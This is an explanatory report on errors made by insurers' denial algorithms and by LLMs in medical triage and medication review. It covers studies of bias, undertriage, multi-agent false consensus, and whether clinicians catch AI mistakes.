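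Several of the patients in the lawsuit lost their appeals. Carol Clemens, who by the plaintiffs' account couldn't walk unaided or eat solid food, lost hers in December 2023. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later, and was in hospital with bleeding around the brain by 9 January. Her denial would count as correct in any statistic based on appeals, but the plaintiffs present it as one of the most harmful mistakes.

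A better way to measure errors would be for independent clinicians to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. This review would measure errors in the insurer's decisions, but measuring errors in the program's predictions would require comparing the number of days it predicted for each patient with the number the patient turned out to need.

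### A doctor's signature every second

PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers a given test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software and that it denies nobody care because the review takes place after treatment, but a denial at that stage can still leave the patient with the bill.

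A doctor can't open a patient's file in just over a second, let alone consider whether the patient had an unusual reason for the test, so the doctor's signature adds nothing to the rule. If the doctors did sign claims in batches, PxDx was in effect autonomous, because no clinician approved each decision individually. Experiments on clinicians have found that slower review can also be weak.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients suing Cigna asked a California court in October 2026 to let them represent 3 million members.

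### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Years earlier, a case in Arkansas had shown how badly fixed rules can serve individual patients. The state's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed until 2016, when the state began to use an algorithm instead. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the algorithm used the answers to place the person in a category, which determined the number of hours.

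Colin Lecher described the results in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with most everyday tasks, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In response to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that another person had none because they were an amputee.

The assessor's answer was literally true, and the algorithm could process it as its designers intended. A nurse setting the hours herself would never have concluded that someone needed less help because he had lost a foot. This is therefore a non-human error, even though the system was not trained on data.

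Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the cuts in court, and the case revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017. The following year, a judge ruled that the state had adopted the algorithm without properly notifying the public.

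The state argued that an algorithm would be more consistent than individual nurses. Even a consistent algorithm depends on a value judgement, like those in the liver formula, about how many hours each category should get.

### Medicare pays companies to review care

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. It carried out fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial of more reviews, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers a short list of treatments that the government thinks doctors overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and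 keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

Technology companies use AI to help review the requests for advance approval. Under the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment doesn't meet the criteria. A doctor who doesn't ask for approval in advance can still treat the patient, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

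This division of labour is sensible because a wrong approval in WISeR usually costs money, though it can also expose a patient to needless surgery, while a wrong denial may leave her without treatment she needs. The autonomous chest X-ray programs work similarly, since their decision is final only when it clears the patient.

The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent wasteful care. If the share were 10%, a company would get $1,000 for a refusal that stops a $10,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS also adjusts payments for the quality of the companies' work, which should discourage careless denials. How well this works depends on whether CMS checks refusals that nobody contests, because counting successful appeals would miss most mistakes if few people appeal.

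### Laws against denial by algorithm alone

Several states now restrict how insurers may use such software. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI must also take the patient's medical history into account and may not base its output solely on group data. This second rule addresses the mistake of treating a group average as a limit for every patient. Since September 2025, Texas has banned the use of automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

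Arizona's wording matters because a one-second signature might satisfy a law that only requires a doctor to decide. Even a requirement for individual review is hard to enforce unless regulators can see how long doctors spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

These laws also leave out many patients, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, or employers that pay for their workers' care directly, in this way. For Medicare Advantage, the closest equivalent is a federal rule that took effect in 2024. CMS explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but must consider her actual condition and can't end her cover based on the prediction alone.

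### Notice, reasons, appeal and money

A patient who loses cover has little time to respond. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, had a metal frame and four pins holding her injured leg still when she learned on 14 September 2023 that her cover would end on the 16th. An independent reviewer decided in her favour on 27 September, but the plaintiffs say the insurer had sent her a second denial by then. She appealed again after a further notice in October and lost, although she still couldn't walk. Her condition may have changed between the two decisions, but a patient who faces repeated denials can lose her cover after one failed appeal, even if she won the earlier ones.

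Patients also have to decide whether to appeal before they know exactly why they lost cover. In a footnote, UnitedHealth Group explains that patients receive a standard notice when their cover is ending, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal. Medicare regulates both documents, so the insurer didn't invent this process. But a patient can hardly judge her chances without the reasons, and "not medically necessary" gives her nothing to dispute. If the insurer wrote that she could walk to the bathroom alone, her therapist could reply that she had fallen there the day before.

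The plaintiffs also allege that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. The company denies this. Even if the company is right that doctors never rely on these reports, patients should be able to see them, because a wrong entry about a patient's home or her ability to walk could still affect when a coordinator reviews her case.

A patient waiting for an appeal decision can stay in the nursing home and risk a bill of several hundred dollars a day, or go home and risk a fall. If she wins, she gets her cover back, but the reviewer has no power to make the insurer change its system. A fault that affects thousands of patients can therefore remain after many successful appeals. If insurers had to keep paying until the first independent decision, they would take on some of this risk, which they can bear more easily than patients can. However,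 some patients would then appeal only to gain a few more days.

Medicare Advantage insurers receive a set payment for each member, so they generally keep more money when they pay for less care. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created the programme partly to control costs, and that CMS accepts such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. This is a fair point, since some patients stay in nursing homes longer than they need to. A nursing home that charges by the day also has a financial interest in recommending longer stays. The organisations that hear the first independent appeals in Medicare don't profit from either decision, but they review only the cases that patients appeal.

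## Language models that judge symptoms and medicines

The software that insurers and Arkansas used worked from records and questionnaires. A large language model (LLM) works from whatever people type, so a patient can describe her symptoms in her own words and ask how soon she should see a doctor. But the input then includes the way she writes as well as the medical facts.

### Why the same patient can get different answers

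The Adelaide hip-fracture program gives the same film the same score every time. An LLM builds its answer one word at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given everything written so far. If $x$ is the text it has received, the probability of an answer made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

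The text $x$ includes the patient's message and any instructions from the developer. The formula does not distinguish symptoms from other features of the text, so a spelling mistake, the order of two sentences or a friend's opinion that the patient repeats can also change the answer. Training should teach a model to ignore most irrelevant details, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The software usually picks each word at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the unadjusted probabilities are 60% for advising a patient to stay at home and 40% for advising them to see a doctor. At a temperature of 0.7, these become 64% and 36%, and two runs on the same message would disagree 46% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the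 model would nearly always advise staying at home, so its advice would be more consistent but no more likely to be right.

A false premise in the question can also mislead a model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested models from before 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o handled missing information well, but its accuracy dropped when the prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively. The paper advises users to hedge, but a patient who is convinced of the wrong diagnosis is unlikely to do so.

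### Typing errors, slang and gender

In June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Medium is the Message*, a test of how much the style of a patient's message affects the advice a language model gives. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 20B, a model built for medicine. The messages came from a Reddit health forum and a set of invented cancer cases that GPT-4 had written. The researchers left out conditions that affect only one sex, and changed each message in nine ways meant to preserve its medical content. They then checked whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinic or have something further, such as a laboratory test.

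An invented pair shows how they counted. One message reads "I have felt more tired than usual for a week. Is this normal?" The other is identical except for a few extra spaces and the spelling "tierd". If a model tells the first patient to see her doctor and the second to rest at home, it has changed its answer. For $n$ messages with original answers $a_i$ and new answers $a'_i$, the rate of changed answers is

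$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a'_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise. Some answers would change anyway, because the models choose words partly at random. The researchers therefore also ran the original messages more than once and compared the two rates. If 15 answers in 100 change after someone adds typing errors, and 8 in 100 change when the message stays the same, the typing errors account for 7 percentage points.

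The table shows how many percentage points the rate of advice to manage at home rose above the rate for unchanged messages, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Changed answers | Wrong advice to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
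| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice about clinic visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. Advice to manage at home rose by about 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports this rise as 7 to 9 percent, but that is the paper's figure for answers that changed in either direction.

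Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is the hardest change to make without altering the medical content. A patient who writes that her chest is "on fire" may be in more pain than one who reports a burning feeling. Llama 3 8B made the tone and gender changes and sorted the models' answers, so its mistakes may account for some of the differences, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Adding capitals and extra spaces changed 5 to 6 answers in 100, which is more convincing evidence because these edits can't change a symptom.

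The changes harmed women more than men. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. With most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly tell women than men that they didn't need to visit a clinic. In several versions, the models' answers about managing at home changed more often for men, but women still received more of the wrong advice. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

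Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, because mistakes in one direction offset improvements in the other. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed the extra patients who were wrongly told to stay at home. In a separate test with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points.

These errors are non-human only if doctors don't make them when faced with the same changes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the models were sensitive to changes that didn't affect clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the two by giving models and clinicians the same cases with changes to gender, style and format. Tone can affect doctors too, and Gourabathina and colleagues cite research that links a patient's emotional or uncertain manner to differences in care. But it seems very unlikely that a doctor would send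 a patient home because of a double space.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

All four models in the MIT study are now old. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days earlier, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes that figure to ChatGPT Health, but the figure is for ChatGPT as a whole.

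In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch, when it ran on a model called gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 cases, each with and without findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport. This gave 960 different messages, and the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each.

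Three doctors on the research team set the correct level for each case, using published guidelines. They worked independently and agreed closely. For half of the case descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Responses | Chatbot chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
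| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot therefore underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%, the figure that most news reports used. But those responses concerned only two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, the chatbot did not underestimate the urgency in any of its 128 responses. Combining the two tests would give an error rate of 17%. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot misses emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they ask about.

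The chatbot's explanations are more revealing than the percentage. In the asthma case, it correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also recognised ketoacidosis in some patients but called it mild and recommended waiting. A doctor who had recognised the danger would be less likely to make this mistake than one who had overlooked it.

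One patient described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. A banner offering a crisis line appeared for all 16 versions of the message without test results, but for none of the versions in which the researchers included normal blood tests. This looks even less like a human error than the previous result, because normal blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. The advice was the same in both cases, to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, so the banner may come from separate software rather than from the LLM, but its loss matters to the patient either way.

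OpenAI objected that the study didn't represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The objection about realism deserves more attention than this disclaimer, which is a weak defence because OpenAI also presents the tool as a way to find out how urgently to see a clinician.

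### How much depends on the form of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested other models. In one experiment, they wrote their own description of an asthma emergency and asked each model about it 25 times, either requiring it to choose one of four lettered options or letting it answer freely. In free answers, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency option 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 picked it every time.

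A doctor who would tell a patient to go to hospital would also tick the box marked "hospital". The mismatch between the models' written advice and the lettered options they choose is therefore another error that a human clinician would not make, and it makes any single test of an LLM hard to interpret.

The researchers next gave the 60 original case descriptions to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using versions without a friend's comment or an obstacle to care. They also rewrote the messages to sound more like a patient's writing while keeping every fact.

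| Message and answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free answers did worse on the emergencies. When the cases were in the patient's wording, every answer that underestimated the urgency advised being seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or she couldn't check them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of these answers considered the advice safe. It is reasonable for someone who has a meter and will use it, but a confused patient living alone may not have one or may not use it.

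That doctor also questioned whether the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department, although Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. If doctors disagree about this patient, some of the 28 asthma errors may not be errors. The five ketoacidosis errors are harder to dispute. If a panel of doctors who had not helped write the cases had answered them under the same conditions, their answers would have shown how many of the misses were model-only errors.

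In the released data, ChatGPT Health made one mistake on the plain versions of the four emergency descriptions. For the asthma patient without test results, it chose the emergency department in the plain version but gave less urgent advice in the other 15 versions. The researchers ran each version only once, so it is unclear whether the added details or chance caused the difference.

### Patients who leave things out

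In all these tests, the chatbot receives the relevant facts in one message. A randomised study of the public by Bean and colleagues, cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, suggests that errors also arise when people leave out symptoms or misapply the chatbot's correct advice. Healthcare Brew describes a British study in which general-purpose LLMs gave most users the wrong level of urgency. According to OPB, OpenAI replied that the earlier research used an older ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the problems.

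Small failures at each step add up. Suppose a patient mentions the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the chatbot then gives the right advice 90% of the time, and she follows it 80% of the time. The chatbot leads her to the right care in only about half of such cases, although it would score 90% on a test that gave it complete information.

Follow-up questions from a chatbot might recover the missing symptom, though a better model can't fix all of this. Of the free answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% included at least one direct question to the patient, and 60% made going to hospital depend on information the model hadn't been given. Their test, like the original, ended before the patient could reply. They propose scripted conversations with fixed patient answers, so that every model can get the same information through questions.

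### Newer models and comparisons with doctors

Newer models still underestimate some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4, Gemini in 8 and Grok in 11. The difference between ChatGPT-5.5's rate of 8% and the 52% for ChatGPT Health doesn't measure progress, because the cases and scoring were different.

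A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help identify the emergencies it underestimates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 descriptions of patients. The chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a human would have sent very few.

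LLMs have beaten doctors in some tests. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, cite a comparison in which AMIE, a medical LLM from Google, outperformed primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnosis and communication. AMIE interviewed simulated patients, which is closer to a consultation than answering multiple-choice questions, so the result counts in favour of LLMs. But a model that scores well on average can still make rare, dangerous mistakes, and a test with simulated patients doesn't show whether real patients would misapply the advice at home.

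### The NHS medication review

Normand and colleagues evaluated an LLM on real patients' records, which are longer and messier than test cases. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for unsafe prescribing among patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model received each patient's coded history but no free-text notes, and it couldn't look anything up. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then assessed its output for 277 patients.

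The researchers scored the model in stages. It had to detect that a patient had a problem, identify all of her problems correctly, and propose the right action.

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Patients with a problem: flagged | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| Of those flagged: every problem right | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| Of those with every problem right: right action | 71 of 121 (58.7%) |
| Patients without a problem: not flagged | 59 of 71 (83.1%) |

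The model was completely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, it was completely right for only 71, or about a third. The researchers chose many complicated patients, so the rate among ordinary patients could well be higher.

Even the perfect score for flagging is less certain than it looks, because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had initially flagged, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had initially cleared. From these rates, they calculated that the model should agree with a fixed set of correct answers about 88% of the time. The clinician agreed with it 95.7% of the time, which suggests that the output influenced some of the clinician's judgements.

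### How the medication reviews went wrong

The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a drug for a serious condition, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart drug in a frail 80-year-old |
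| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of one drug as a duplicate |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Giving a heart drug the wrong ingredient |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Only 14% of the failures came from wrong facts, so giving the model a better drug reference would not fix most of them. The model had more trouble applying correct knowledge to a particular patient. The missing notes probably explain part of this, because a doctor's letter might have recorded that the frail woman no longer wanted preventive treatment.

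Part of the overconfidence probably came from the instructions. The researchers told the model to propose specific actions, and said a specialist referral didn't count unless it stated what should happen. They did this to prevent constant advice to see a doctor, but it also discouraged the caution that the clinician later found lacking. In 42 patients, the model acted before gathering the information it needed. A version that could ask for a missing test result or hand over the case might avoid some of these errors.

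The duplicate prescription is a clearer case of an error that a human clinician would not make. A 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A British pharmacist would recognise this arrangement immediately. The model recommended stopping the smaller tablet, even though its instructions included an explanation that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose.

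In three patients' reviews, the model wrongly implied that the heart drug Monomil XL contained clopidogrel, that it was a calcium channel blocker, and that it was an opioid. A doctor who didn't know the brand might also guess wrongly, but she would be unlikely to make three different guesses with equal confidence.

An experienced clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone carried out the recommendation without checking it, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could cause severe harm, because the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. These grades are useful for thinking about Utah's trials of AI prescribing, but medication reviews involve slower decisions than emergency care, so the same kind of mistake could do more harm elsewhere.

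The researchers also tested whether a patient's stated ethnicity changed the results by adding a line describing each patient as white, Asian or Black. The average scores were almost identical. This is reassuring about average quality, but individual patients could still have received different advice. The MIT study had already shown that many answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

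### Errors that resemble human ones

Doctors also make some of these mistakes, such as settling on an answer too early, following a guideline too rigidly or deferring to a confident opinion. LLMs are trained on text that people wrote, so they probably reproduce some of these mistakes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to an early suggestion, by adding a comment from someone close to the patient, such as a friend who thought the problem was "nothing serious". In cases where doctors accepted two levels of urgency, the model's answer shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment, compared with 3.3% without. The effect was statistically significant but modest in practice, because 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable. Where only one answer was right, the comments had no significant effect.

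The chatbot also tends to choose the middle of the scale, like an unsure person filling in a questionnaire. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be rare in the training data. If so, the chatbot's behaviour has a different cause from the person's, and more training on severe cases might correct it.

If a friend's reassurance misleads the model, it may also mislead the doctor who checks the model's answer. A pharmacist, however, would immediately spot the odder mistake about ramipril.

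### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Asking several models can help catch an error that a single run makes by chance, but it works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If instead 5% of cases mislead all three, and their other errors are independent, all three are wrong in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often, even though each model's error rate is still 10%.

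Real models do share errors. All seven image-reading systems in the ClinEdge test failed on the same eleven cases. In Fraile Navarro's test, all six models gave the asthma patient without test results less urgent advice than the reference whenever they answered the patient's wording freely. The doctor who doubted the reference might say the models were right, but their agreement doesn't show whether they were, because they would also agree if they had all learned the same mistake.

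Letting models discuss a case can make the problem worse. Some developers build teams of LLM "agents", each with a role such as cardiologist or radiologist, which exchange opinions and produce a joint answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited six such designs across 14,400 cases, using models that included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The teams did better than a single model in some settings, but often did worse when the single model was already good.

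In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the final answer gave too much weight to an agent's role. This problem became more common, rising from 35% when the teams first tried to combine their views to 69% by the third attempt. In 5.1% of cases, an incorrect consensus overrode a minority that had the right answer. A reader who saw only the final summary wouldn't know that anyone had disagreed.

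Another LLM did the auditing, so these rates are approximate. Medical experts checked 200 of the failures it flagged and rejected 48. Repetition would still be very common even if a similar share of the other flags were wrong, but the figure for overruled minorities is less certain.

Human teams have the same weakness, since a junior doctor may hesitate to contradict a consultant. But a cardiologist has training and experience that a radiologist lacks, while agents that run on the same model differ mainly in their instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that in 42.7% of cases an agent failed to use the specialist knowledge its role required. It would be safer to question different models separately and show the clinician every answer. If the models disagree, the case should go to a human, and if they agree, someone still has to check the answer against the patient's record.

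## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

The usual safeguard against a system's errors is a clinician who reviews its output before it affects the patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. But review works only if the reviewer notices the errors the system makes, and AHRQ warns that human reviewers are not always effective or consistent.

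Suppose a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those errors, but also overrules a share $w$ of the right answers. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w.$$

If a system is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but overrules 5% of its right answers still leaves 9.5% of decisions wrong. That is little better than no review. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors and overrules 2% of the right answers leaves 3.8% wrong. A hospital can't tell from the system's accuracy which kind of reviewer it has. To find out how well clinicians do, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice.

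### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues published one such trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

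Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the others averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

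These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were right. If the two groups did equally well on cases with correct advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is far below 90.5%, but most of the time the wrong advice didn't lead to a wrong diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors had not read the advice.

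The trial was small. It had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. The researchers also wrote the errors, and doctors might find a model's own errors easier or harder to spot.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against the machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Radiologists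 who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same on both sets of mammograms, unless one set was harder.

A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may check the next one less carefully.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other LLMs had rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

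The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But the ClinEdge and asthma tests suggested that LLMs make some of the same errors on their own, and the light could be green when they do.

### Biased models and heat maps

An older American study more directly tested an error that a human clinician would not make. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

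Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, according to Physician's Weekly. One biased model, for example, gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the results:

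| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 73% |
| Standard model | up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |

The heat maps did not stop the biased models from misleading participants, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. This is evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard.

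The model gave a breathless old man a high probability of pneumonia based on his age alone, which no competent clinician would do. But the result looked ordinary, and a reviewer sees only the result. She may therefore be no better at catching an error like this than a human one, unless the result itself looks absurd.

In this study, one biased prediction reduced accuracy about four times as much as one standard prediction improved it. Without heat maps, AI advice would therefore still improve average accuracy if the bias affected fewer than about one patient in five. That average would combine a large drop in accuracy for patients over 80 with a small gain for everyone else.

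### An LLM that checks the clinician

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and 121 of them reported some benefit. However, many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and few measured what happened to patients.

Some of the best evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where the clinician decides and an LLM looks for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya.

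AI Consult shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red message for a serious one. The officer may ignore the yellow bell but has to acknowledge the red message before continuing. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the other. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, the AI group made fewer errors of every kind.

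| Type of error | Reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

The figures for diagnosis imply that errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%.

At first, many clinicians did not act on the alerts. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, which signals a serious concern. In the group without the tool, the software recorded these alerts but showed them to nobody. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, a difference that could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

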